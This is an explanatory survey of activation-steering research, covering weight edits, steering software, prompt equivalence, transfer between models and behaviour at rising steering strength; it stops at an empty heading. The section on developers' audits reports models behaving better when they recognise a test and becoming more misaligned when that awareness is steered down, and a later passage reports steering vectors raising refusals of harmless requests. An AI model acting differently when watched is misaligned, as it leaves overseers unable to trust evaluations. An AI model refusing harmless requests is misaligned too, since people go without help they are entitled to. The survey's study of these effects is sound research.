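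In November 2026, researchers disagreed in public over whether a change to a model's weights was really activation steering. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without training it. Qwen tends to repeat the same few lines when it reasons at length, and it hit the limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of the MATH-500 problems. After Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, Qwen hit the limit on 33% of problems and its accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues presented this as a language model natively reading and writing weights. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) replied that Astra had applied activation steering.

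The algebra supports Wang and colleagues. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes how Astra computed a direction, d, for looping. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It averaged the residual stream over each kind of text, took the difference between the two averages and rescaled it to length 1. This is the method used for formality, applied to looping.

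Astra then edited the last matrix of the feed-forward step in two layers. The output of that step is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns, where the current activations a are the weights in the sum. Astra changed 64 columns in each layer as follows:

new column = old column − α × (d · old column) × d

The dot product measures how far the column points toward looping. At α = 1 the edit removes that component. At α = 6, the value Astra settled on, the component becomes −5 times what it was, so a column that used to push toward looping pushes away from it five times as hard. Since every edited column changes only along d, the whole edit adds

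(s · a) × d

to the stream at each token, where s is a fixed list with one number per column. It is a push along a fixed direction whose size depends linearly on the current activations. If s · a is −4 in the middle of a loop and −0.1 in normal reasoning, the edit pushes hard against the loop and barely touches the rest. An ordinary steering vector would push equally hard in both places.

On practice problems, accuracy rose from about 9% to 33% when Astra edited every column in the two layers at α = 1, and to 48% at α = 3. Editing the selected columns at α = 6 raised it to 55%. A random direction gave 12.5%, so most of the gain came from the particular direction rather than from disturbing the model.

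Wang and colleagues improved on the edit by keeping d and training s, which they call a sensing vector. Barry found s by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. Under the constraints, the push had to be strong on looping tokens and almost zero on productive ones. Astra had needed about 15 minutes to find d and eight hours of trial and error to choose the columns and the strength. Barry's program replaced the trial and error with a couple of calculations that took about a minute each, and it changed an eighth as many weights.

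| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | School math (GSM8K) | Instruction following (IFEval) | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 16,291 |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's own text | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 | 16,271 |

Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts were a substantially more effective source for the direction d than Qwen's real output. In Barry's results, Astra's texts had an advantage of about four points on the mathematics tests and none on instruction following.

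The edit removed an obstacle in Qwen's long reasoning mode but did not add mathematical ability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model already scores 44% to 52% on MATH-500 in its default mode, with long reasoning switched off. On Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

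Editing weights can also have the same effect as adding a constant vector. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained only the 140 to 139,750 weights in Qwen with the largest gradients. Training mostly changed weights that read from one nearly constant channel in each of the first three layers. Qwen has no bias terms, but a weight multiplied by a nearly constant input acts as one. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those channels. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's scored 62.2% on MATH-500, 10 points above Astra's alone.

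A researcher with a formality vector can keep it separate or write it into the weights. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts steering vectors into edits of individual model components, without training. An edited model runs in any software without extra computation, but the steering can no longer be set separately for each request, as it can with a vector.

A direction can also come from the model's weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a model toward a behavior and another toward its opposite, subtracts one set of weight changes from the other, and adds the difference to the model's weights. This method often generalized to new situations better than activation steering did, but it requires two training runs.

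### Software and speed

Anyone who can run an open model can steer it, because steering adds almost no computation. In Llama 3.3 70B, multiplying a vector by α and adding it at one layer takes about 16,000 operations per token, while running the model takes roughly 140 billion.

Steering software can slow a model far more than the added arithmetic does. Fast serving programs process many requests in optimized batches, and research code that interrupts the model to change its activations often can't use those optimizations. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) built steering into vLLM, one of these fast programs, and made it 10.8 to 22.3 times faster than earlier steering frameworks. Because the comparison is with other steering software rather than an unsteered model, a company can't use it to estimate how much steering would add to its bill. It does suggest that older tools caused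 much of the slowness people associate with steering. *EasySteer* supports both calculated and learned vectors and includes ready-made ones for eight areas of application. IBM's AISteer360, another open toolkit, puts activation steering in the same library as prompting, decoding and weight-based methods, which makes it easier to try several on the same task.

### Developers steering their own models

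The developer of a closed model can steer it too. Anthropic has used steering in safety audits before release, mainly to deal with evaluation awareness. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in normal use, which would make the audit's results too favorable.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers used steering in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They noticed that sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluations became active more often over the course of post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They built some steering vectors from these features and others from contrasting statements that a scenario was fictional or real. Steering with these vectors reduced how often the model said it was being tested and, in some cases, increased the rate of misaligned responses.

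That increase has two possible explanations. Some of the model's good behavior may have depended on recognizing the test, or the added vectors may have damaged its behavior in general. To tell them apart, researchers need control vectors that have nothing to do with evaluations. According to gentic.news, a team at the UK AI Security Institute included many such controls when it replicated the steering method from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's tests.)

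Another check is to build a model whose behavior in normal use is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to use type hints, a kind of label in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. A steering vector suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated and made it act as if it were deployed. This is good evidence that the technique can work, although a behavior that researchers trained into a model may be easier to suppress than one that emerged by itself.

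Anthropic's audits have since covered more than test awareness. *Overview*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview *System Card* (April 2026), reports that in an analysis of the model's internals, positive emotions made the model act more impulsively, while negative emotions made it more careful.

In the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator uses interpretability tools to read the model's internal states when reviewing each transcript from the behavioral audit, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far awareness of being tested shaped the model's behavior. The score was 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behavior. One way to get such an estimate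 would be to rerun the same scenarios with the awareness steered down, and with control vectors for comparison.

Anthropic also planned to steer a model that customers were using. In June 2026, it announced in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that, in a narrow set of cases, it would alter requests and use steering to keep the model from helping people develop rival frontier models. It would not tell users, who would have received ordinary-looking replies with no way to check whether a vector had shaped them. The plan drew a strong negative reaction, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card, reports that Anthropic changed course within 48 hours. According to the changelog in the revised card, the safeguard now passes such requests to an Opus model instead, and the user can see the switch.

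## Whether prompts or open models can stand in for access to activations

A customer of a closed model can't add a vector to its activations, but prompting it or experimenting on an open model might be an adequate substitute. If some prompt had the same effect as a steering vector, the customer would not need access to activations. If open models closely resembled closed ones, the customer could steer an open model and apply what she learned to the closed one.

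### Why no prompt matches a steered state exactly

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, no prompt can put a model in the same internal state as a steering vector does.

Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows some 16 billion two-token prompts, and the number of prompts up to any given length is finite. At a given layer, each prompt produces one activation vector at its last token. These prompts can therefore reach only finitely many points in a continuous space, and a vector chosen at random is almost surely not one of them.

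A real steering vector isn't random, because a researcher calculates it from the model's own activations. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the weights as random instead. They fix the prompt to be steered, a rival prompt and the texts used to build the vector, and define

g(weights) = squared distance between the steered state and the rival prompt's natural state

This function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or nonzero with probability 1 at a randomly drawn point. For example, x² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a random number from a bell curve has probability zero of being either. The theorem therefore needs only one setting of the weights at which g isn't zero, and Mishra and colleagues construct one. The result extends from one rival prompt to all of them because prompts are countable, and countably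 many probabilities of zero still add up to zero.

A random vector is the easiest case. If the vector is zero, the question is whether two different prompts can produce the same state, and *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) had already shown that they almost surely can't. The construction is harder for a difference of means, but the conclusion is the same.

A researcher could also choose the vector to equal the difference between the states two prompts produce at one token, so that steering the first prompt reproduces the second's state. If the states were 2 and 5, a vector of 3 would make them match. But steering adds the same vector at the next token, where the states might be 4 and 9 and matching them would take a vector of 5, so the match almost surely fails there.

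The proof assumes that the feed-forward layers use smooth functions, that training started from random weights and ran for a finite number of steps, and that the program adds the vector at every position. For a difference of means, it also assumes that the example texts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every text of a set. Chat prompts break the last condition because they all start with the same tokens, which mark the user's turn. The proof therefore doesn't cover such prompts, but the theorem probably still holds for them because tokens common to both sets tend to cancel in the subtraction.

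The proof also relies on exact real numbers, which computers don't use. A state in Llama 3.3 70B consists of 8,192 numbers, and at 16 bits each there are about 10^39,457 possible states. There are more possible prompts of 7,750 tokens than that, and this length is well within the model's limit, so some prompts must share a state. Such a pair is unlikely to turn up in practice. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports none in large sets of prompts for Llama 3 and Qwen models, at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits, a modest number of prompts shared a state.

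### Looking for the missing prompt

Nobody can check every prompt, so Mishra and colleagues tried to work backwards from the activations to a prompt. They used an existing algorithm, SipIt, which goes through the vocabulary at the first position until a token reproduces the recorded state, keeps that token and moves on to the next position. They ran it on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to about a billion parameters. They tested two steering vectors, one that made refusals less likely and one that gave the model an evil persona, with ten prompts for each.

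SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token every time when given steered ones. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt, and the model gave its normal, unsteered reply to it. The pattern also held in a 4-bit version of Llama.

This fits the theorem but adds little to it. The state at the first position depends on only one token, so the search compares the steered state with at most a few hundred thousand others, and after any sizable push it will match none of them. SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original. A longer prompt might come close to the steered state at its last token, but Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

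### Different states can produce the same text

Another experiment by Mishra and colleagues matters more to someone who only cares about the output. They put a steered reply into the prompt and told Llama 3.2 1B to copy it. The model copied it word for word, but its activations at those words still differed from the steered ones. This supports the theorem, as they say. But they also write in a caption that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", which is true only if "behavior" means the model's internal states, since a prompt did reproduce the steered text.

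The theorem also holds at any steering strength other than zero. If a program multiplied a formality vector by one millionth before adding it, the model would almost always write the same reply as it would have without the vector, yet no prompt could reach its state. We therefore can't infer how unusual a reply is from the fact that no prompt can reach the state that produced it.

Mishra and colleagues warn researchers not to treat success with a steering vector as evidence that a user could get the same behavior with a prompt. That is good advice, but the theorem doesn't show that no such prompt exists, so someone has to try prompts to find out.

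*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, compares input text with a steering vector that makes a model answer English questions in German. The vector was the difference between the mean activations for German texts and for their English counterparts. Adding it to Gemma 2 2B's activations produced German answers on 27 of 30 prompts (90%). Input text alone, without changing the activations, produced them on 26 (86.7%). On Qwen3-1.7B, input text succeeded on 96.7% of prompts.

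German is an easy case, since most models will answer in German if asked. Akar needed an open model to find the text, although using it requires only text access. Each text imitates the vector at a single strength, with no α to adjust, so a user who wanted half the effect would have to find another text or use graded instructions.

Whether a prompt and a steering vector are equivalent depends on whether one compares the model's internal states or its behavior. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues compare behavior in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). They argue that a steering vector and examples in a prompt both change the probability the model assigns to a concept, which they call its belief, and that the vector does so by adding a constant to the log-odds. Mishra and colleagues object that the two are not equivalent inside the model.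 Both positions can be correct, because two interventions can shift the same odds by the same amount through different internal states.

How far a steered model's state is from its normal states probably predicts its output better than whether some prompt can produce exactly the same state. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared two routes between states on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Both routes involved changing the model's activations. Steering in a straight line led to outputs far from those the model normally gives, while steering along a path fitted to its natural activations kept them much closer to normal.

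### What a prompt does to the activations

Going from a prompt to a vector is much easier than going from a vector to a prompt, at least for someone with activation access. She can run the same reply through the model twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and subtract:

effect of the prompt at a token = state with the prompt − state without it

Adding a separate correction at every layer and token could exactly recreate the activations that a prompt produces. But calculating the corrections requires the prompt, so this gains nothing over prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) asked in *Steer Like the LLM* whether a simpler intervention could have the same effect.

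A constant steering vector could replace the prompt perfectly if all these differences had the same direction and length. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the lengths vary widely. When they prompted Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, meaning to flatter and agree with the user, the prompt strongly affected some tokens and barely affected others. The effect was consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn toward or away from flattery. A constant vector adds the same change at every token, even in the middle of a word.

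Their alternative, PSR (short for prompt steering replacement), keeps a fixed direction v but calculates the size of the push from the current state h:

h ← h + α × max(0, w · h + b) × v

PSR adds nothing at a token where w · h + b is −2, and 3α times v at a token where it is 3. GPT-6 Astra's edit to Qwen worked similarly.

To train PSR, Heyman and Vandeputte first have the model write replies with the prompt, and discard those that a judge model rates as incoherent or lacking the trait. They then keep the model's own weights frozen and adjust w, b and v, usually to bring the steered states as close as possible to the prompted ones. One version acts at a single layer and another at every layer.

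The score is the remaining mismatch as a fraction of the prompt's effect, so a method that did nothing would score 1. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the single-layer methods scored above 1 at the layer where they acted, which is worse than not steering. Their scores fell below 1 in later layers, so the rest of the model partly corrected the mismatch. The all-layer version of PSR did best. From layer 10 onward, its states were closer to the prompted ones than the states produced by a differently worded prompt for the same trait.

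PSR was less successful with instructions about format. For several types of instruction, training barely reduced the mismatch, which suggests that one direction isn't enough to represent them. Some also include a number, such as a request for three sections, and a vector trained for "sections" in general can't specify how many. On personality traits, PSR mostly controlled the model better than a constant vector at a single layer.

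Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out when steering can exactly match a prompt within one attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention step. A head outputs a weighted average of values from earlier tokens. Suppose the last token of a question has weight 1 and value 2, and the user adds a prompt token with weight 3 and value 6. Together they contribute the same as one token with weight 4 and value 5. Steering the existing token to that weight and value therefore has the same effect on the head as adding the prompt token.

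This works only if the vector can change the token's attention weight independently of its value. The result covers one attention head in one layer, with all other states held fixed, and matching generally became less accurate with longer prompts. Zhu and Zhu do not extend the result to a whole model, but because of it they tried steering only a few tokens, starting at the end of the prompt. Steering just one token often kept much of the effect of steering the entire reply. A prompt similarly comes before the reply and influences every later token through attention.

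### Open models as a guide to closed ones

PSR and single-token steering both require access to activations, so a customer of a closed model could try them only on an open one. Whether her findings would carry over to the closed model depends on how similar the two models are. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured this for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

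Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ dataset. For each question, they recorded the model's log-odds between the two answers, which requires only log-probabilities. Then they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. Two models that agree on the first measure give similar answers with similar confidence, and if they agree on the second, they also depend on the same sentences.

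The table shows the median agreement between pairs of models, measured by r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The last two rows require activations, so they cover only open models.

| What the researchers compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.718 |
| Change in log-odds after deleting a sentence | 0.451 |
| Change in log-odds after deleting a word | 0.168 |
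| Size of the change in the final state after deleting a sentence | 0.843 |
| How closely that change lines up with the yes/no direction | 0.201 |

Models that give the same answers often rely on different parts of the passage. For sentence deletions, the r² of 0.451 falls between the value of about 0.18 expected from shuffled data and the value of at least 0.91 expected from repeated runs of the same model.

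The agreement on answers is also less impressive than it looks, because much of it comes from the models getting the same questions right. Among questions whose correct answer is yes, the median for log-odds drops from 0.718 to 0.498, not far above the 0.428 for sentence deletions.

The last two rows are discouraging for steering. Deleting a sentence moves the final states of two models by similar amounts, but the direction of that movement, toward yes or no, is much less consistent between them. The models therefore differ most in direction, which is what a steering vector specifies. But this evidence is indirect, because Chlenski and colleagues leave steering vectors to future work.

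They also found that an open model's predictions about a closed model can be much more accurate on some questions than on others. They used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of questions where a single sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen picked the right one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words and 29% for chance. In the remaining questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Keeping only the questions on which Qwen was most confident did not improve its predictions.

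Researchers who want to use an open model in place of a closed one should therefore compare the two on the kind of question they care about. That test requires log-probabilities, which Claude and GPT-5 did not return, so Chlenski and colleagues left those models out.

### Carrying a vector from one model to another

A vector built in one model might still be useful in a different model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EXPERTSTEER*, took vectors from models specialized in medicine, finance or mathematics and added them to general-purpose models. Each vector was the direction in the expert model's activations that best separated texts on its subject from other texts. If the two models' residual streams had different widths, a small trained network converted the vector to the target model's width. They added the vector at one to ten layers of the target model, choosing layers where the two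 models' activations had least in common.

The table gives average scores on three benchmarks per subject, before and after steering.

| Target model | Medicine | Finance | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 → 57.0 | 46.0 → 51.5 | 51.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.7 → 54.0 | 65.5 → 70.9 | 55.1 → 57.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.2 → 32.2 | 37.2 → 39.5 | 37.9 → 39.3 |
| The expert itself | 76.6 | 60.0 | 58.6 |

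Every score rose, including when the expert and target models came from different families. In medicine, Llama closed about a fifth of its gap to the expert and Qwen about a sixth, while Gemma barely improved.

This method seems unlikely to transfer much medical knowledge, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a transfer of expertise. The program adds the same vectors whatever the question, so they can't indicate which drug suits which patient. At best, they help the target model use knowledge it already has. The finance results also suggest this, since Qwen was already better than the expert and still gained five points.

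The conversion between widths is also puzzling. Wang and colleagues train the network only to compress the expert's activations to the new width and restore them. That training never involves the target model, so it isn't obvious why the converted vector should point toward medicine in the target's stream. Vectors from the experts did work better than vectors from general-purpose models, which suggests that the direction matters. The main results don't include a comparison with random directions, which would be a stronger test.

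Other researchers do fit a mapping between the two models. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) uses a rotation to translate vectors from one model's activation space to another's. The translated vectors scored an average of 5.6 points lower on its measure of faithfulness than vectors built in the target model, so they kept most of the effect. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a similar rotation on one set of concepts that two models share and applies it to other concepts.

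Steering vectors may not need any translation to work across closely related models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) moved vectors trained to improve mathematics directly between versions of the same Qwen or Llama model, and in most cases the receiving model kept a useful part of the gain. Results are weaker between less closely related models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that directions worked most reliably on text from the model they came from.

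All these methods add the vector to the receiving model's activations, and fitting a rotation usually requires reading those activations too. Customers of GPT-6 or Claude can't read or change the model's activations. Proxy tuning doesn't require access to activations, but it still needs token scores.

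## How behaviour changes as steering strength rises

Someone with access to a model's activations can set any steering strength by multiplying the steering vector by a number, α. In an ordinary transformer, output probabilities change smoothly with α because every step of the computation is continuous. In a model that sends each token to a few of many "expert" sub-networks, they can jump when the choice of experts changes. Even where probabilities change smoothly, the target behaviour often doesn't rise steadily with α, so the common description of steering strength as a dial is only partly right.

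### Why a probability can rise and then fall

Suppose a model can open an email with "Dear", "Hello" or "Hey", whose logits are 0, 1 and 3. Each unit of a formality vector raises the logit of "Dear" by 2 and "Hello" by 1, and leaves "Hey" unchanged.

| α | Logits | "Dear" | "Hello" | "Hey" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% |
| 1 | 2, 2, 3 | 21.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| 2 | 4, 3, 3 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
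| 3 | 6, 4, 3 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |

The vector raises the logit of "Hello" at every step, yet the probability of "Hello" peaks at about 23% when α is 1.5 and then falls, because "Dear" gains faster. Call the amount that each unit of α adds to a token's logit its slope. Then

rate of change of a token's probability = its probability × (its slope − the average slope)

where the average weights each token by its current probability. At α = 0 the average slope is 0.2, well below the slope of "Hello", so "Hello" gains. As probability moves to tokens with high slopes, the average rises. It passes 1 at α = 1.5, and from there "Hello" loses. The average can only rise with α, so a token's probability can turn downwards once but never recover. The token with the highest slope gains throughout, and the one with the lowest slope loses throughout.

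Whether the behaviour increases steadily with steering strength depends on which outputs count as showing it. If "Dear" and "Hello" both count as formal, their combined probability rises from 16% to 42%, 79% and 96%. If the user wants a slightly formal greeting, only "Hello" counts, and its probability rises and then falls. A program that always picks the most likely token would switch directly from "Hey" to "Dear" at α = 1.5 and would not write "Hello" at any strength.

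### A theory for difference-of-means vectors

The slopes in this example are invented. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives such slopes for a difference of means in a very simple model.

The model has no attention or feed-forward layers. Training can assign any vector to each context, and multiplying that vector by the output matrix gives the logits. The vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, one per concept, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one group. Each token has one fixed probability after contexts from its own group and a lower fixed probability after all other contexts, and the trained model reproduces these probabilities exactly.

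Under these assumptions, and ignoring a constant that softmax cancels,

slope of a token = average ln p(token) after examples with the concept − average ln p(token) after examples without it

If a token has a probability of 8% after the examples with the concept and 2% after the others, its slope is ln 4, or 1.39. The target group contains exactly the tokens with positive slopes, so the argument about greetings applies to the whole vocabulary. As α increases, the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall, and in any context the off-target tokens peak at a lower α than the target ones. The position of each peak depends on the context, so the best strength for one prompt may be too high for another.

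The target concept as a whole does better than its individual tokens. Its log-odds rise at a rate equal to the average slope inside the group minus the average slope outside it, which is always positive. The probability of the concept therefore follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%. Some other concepts decline throughout. A concept whose tokens have neither the highest nor the lowest slopes dies out at both extremes. (The paper describes this in words as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula gives a probability of zero.)

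Taimeskhanov and colleagues also calculated the effect on cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. For small α,

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × variance of the slopes × α²

with the variance weighted by the tokens' original probabilities and averaged over contexts. This is the same kind of quantity that Entesari and colleagues used as a penalty. Doubling a small α roughly doubles the effect on the target but quadruples the loss, so weak steering is cheap for what it achieves. The paper concludes that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". That holds for a model that already predicts its training text perfectly, but it says little about a particular task. Steering against loops, for example, raised a small Qwen model's mathematics scores severalfold.

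For real transformers, it has been proved that as the steering strength α becomes very large, the logits approach those the steering vector alone would produce, whatever the prompt. Every curve of behaviour against α must therefore flatten eventually. This happens because each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so the layers' own outputs stay bounded as α grows and the added vector comes to dominate the stream. For example, suppose the stream has length 10 and the steering vector has length 1 and is at right angles to it. After the sum is rescaled to length 1, its component along the vector is 0.71 at α = 10, 0.995 at α = 100 and 0.999 at α = 200.

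The S-shaped curve depends on much stronger assumptions than this limit does. It leaves out the layers between the steering vector and the output, even though those layers can change the slopes as α grows. It also treats a concept as a list of words, which is reasonable for uppercase letters but doubtful for lying.

The theory also covers only one token at a time. Measuring whole replies can distort the curve further, making a gradual change in token probabilities look like a sudden one followed by a plateau. Suppose a reply of 100 tokens counts as joyful if it contains at least one joyful word. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being joyful, about 10% of replies count. At a 1% chance per token, 63% count, and at 5%, over 99% do.

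### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million weights to Qwen 3 8B. They built vectors for twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. In the main tests, they built each vector from 500 texts about the concept and 500 texts that the model had written from an empty prompt. They then added the vector in a middle layer, at every position of the prompt.

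The predictions about single tokens matched the results well. Of the eight tokens most likely at α = 200, most rose in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising. For joy, the dominant words included "happiness" and "ecstatic". For lying, they included "absurd" but also "truth", so steering strongly along that vector does not necessarily make a model lie more. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero steering strength and leveled off at large strengths in both directions.

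The prediction of an S-shaped curve was less reliable. At each strength, the researchers sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false". Joy gave cleaner curves than lying, and vectors in early layers gave the most exceptions. For some concepts and layers, a punctuation mark became the most likely token over part of the range of strengths, and the text became incoherent.

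In one experiment, as Gemma 3 1B was steered more strongly towards evil, its measured evil rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from replies with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge, with examples of sad text that should not count, removed most of that early rise. A reversal in a published curve may therefore come from the scoring rather than the steered model.

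The judge also had instructions to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the sentence made no sense, so replies at the top of an S-shaped curve could be just lists of joyful words. These curves are decent evidence that concept words become steadily more common, but they are little help to a user who wants a readable and moderately joyful reply.

### One vector, four behaviors

The idea of steering strength as a dial rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the view that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space. Hewitt takes two tenets from a 2024 note by Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. The first, "intensity as scaling", is that a longer vector along a direction means more of the concept, or more confidence that it is present. The second, "composition as addition", is that adding the vectors for two concepts represents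 their combination, so the sum of the vectors for feedback and for informal style represents informal feedback. If both tenets held for every steering vector, doubling the steering strength α would give more of the same behavior, and adding two vectors would give both behaviors at once.

Hewitt's learned vectors, described earlier, contradict both tenets. The four-task vector contradicts the first because it produces negative sentiment at one strength, and its effects at the other three strengths aren't simply more or less negative sentiment. The pairs of vectors whose sum has an unrelated effect contradict the second. Hewitt penalized changes to the model's normal output while optimizing the vectors.

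Hewitt concludes that the layers process directions in a highly nonlinear way. They may well do so, but competition between tokens can produce similar results without that nonlinearity. Suppose three tokens A, B and C start with equal logits.

| Vector added | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C | Likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +10 | −10 | +7 | A (95%) |
| Second | −10 | +10 | +7 | B (95%) |
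| Both | 0 | 0 | +14 | C (over 99.9%) |

Everything here is linear up to the softmax. Both vectors push towards C, but this becomes visible only when their effects on A and B cancel. Hewitt's vectors could also be mixtures, each combining several directions that do correspond to concepts, as the hypothesis claims. This defense isn't obviously right, because such a mixture is much harder to arrange for whole replies to varied prompts than for one token. Even if it is right, nobody can tell what a vector contains from its behavior at a single strength.

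Hewitt also responds to the objection that vectors found by optimization are unnatural and so don't count against the hypothesis. He sees no reason to call a difference of means or a sparse-autoencoder feature more natural. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also odd, and he argues that learned vectors steer better while preserving text quality. In his view, anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples. He accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may be truly linear.

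The objection is weaker because the supposedly natural methods don't seem to agree with each other. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used a sparse autoencoder to break down vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B into features, then checked whether those features included the matching concept. Across four steering methods and five layers, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The autoencoders could be at fault, but then their features are a poor standard of naturalness. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a vector that works may be one of many with equivalent effects on behavior. For example, if later layers ignore some direction, adding any amount of it to a vector makes no difference.

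Other papers keep part of the linear account and extend it. *Curveball Steering* (2026) moves activations along curved paths instead of straight lines, and finds this most useful where the activations lie on strongly curved surfaces. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) keeps a central axis but proposes that success also depends on a sample's position in the plane perpendicular to that axis. This would explain why the same vector works on one sample and fails on another.

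Hewitt's result suggests that an ordinary difference-of-means vector might also change behaviour unexpectedly as strength rises, but it doesn't show that it will, because Hewitt's vector was tuned to produce four behaviours. In the simple model above, an ordinary vector can only make its target more likely. This isn't guaranteed in a real model, so a researcher who has tested α = 2 and α = 8 still has to test α = 5.

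### Thresholds and plateaus in free text

Measured refusal curves look much like the S-shape the theory predicts. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports how often Llama 3.1 8B refused 100 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful. With the best of six vectors, the model refused 22% of them at α = 2, 59% at 4, 99% at 6 and 100% at 8. A weaker refusal vector gave 22%, 35%, 70% and 92% at the same strengths, but at α = 8 about a fifth of the outputs were degenerate text. The two vectors had the same effect at α = 2 but differed by 24 percentage points at α = 4, so a single measurement at low strength isn't enough to predict the rest of the curve.

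Average scores can also change smoothly with steering strength while individual replies change abruptly. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied cases in which a model recovers from steering partway through its reply. The steering used sparse-autoencoder features unrelated to the question, and a judge scored the answers out of 100. Weak steering had hardly any effect, while strong steering produced nonsense or repetition. At intermediate strengths, most answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed. An average score of 50 could therefore mean that half the answers failed rather than that the typical answer was half steered. The strength that produced this split varied so much between features that the researchers had to estimate it separately for each one.

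The measured effect of steering sometimes stays nearly flat across the whole range of strengths tested. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026), the effect of emotion vectors on decisions grew steadily between α = 0.6 and α = 1.5 in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, but barely changed in the three Gemma 3 models. The Gemma models already scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on the paper's measure at α = 0.6, higher than most of the other models, so their flat curves don't show that steering had little effect. The effect may have levelled off below α = 0.6, or the measure may pick up changes that have little to do with strength.

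The part of the curve a researcher sees can depend on the layer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) multiplied its strengths by the typical size of the activations at each layer, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2B model and 188 at layer 24. The same settings therefore steered 2.5 times as strongly at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. In a 9B model, most features at a late layer needed more than the highest strength tested. A researcher who used the same range of strengths everywhere might wrongly conclude that late layers can't be steered, when the range was too high for the 2B model and too low for the 9B model.

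### Reversals and negative strengths

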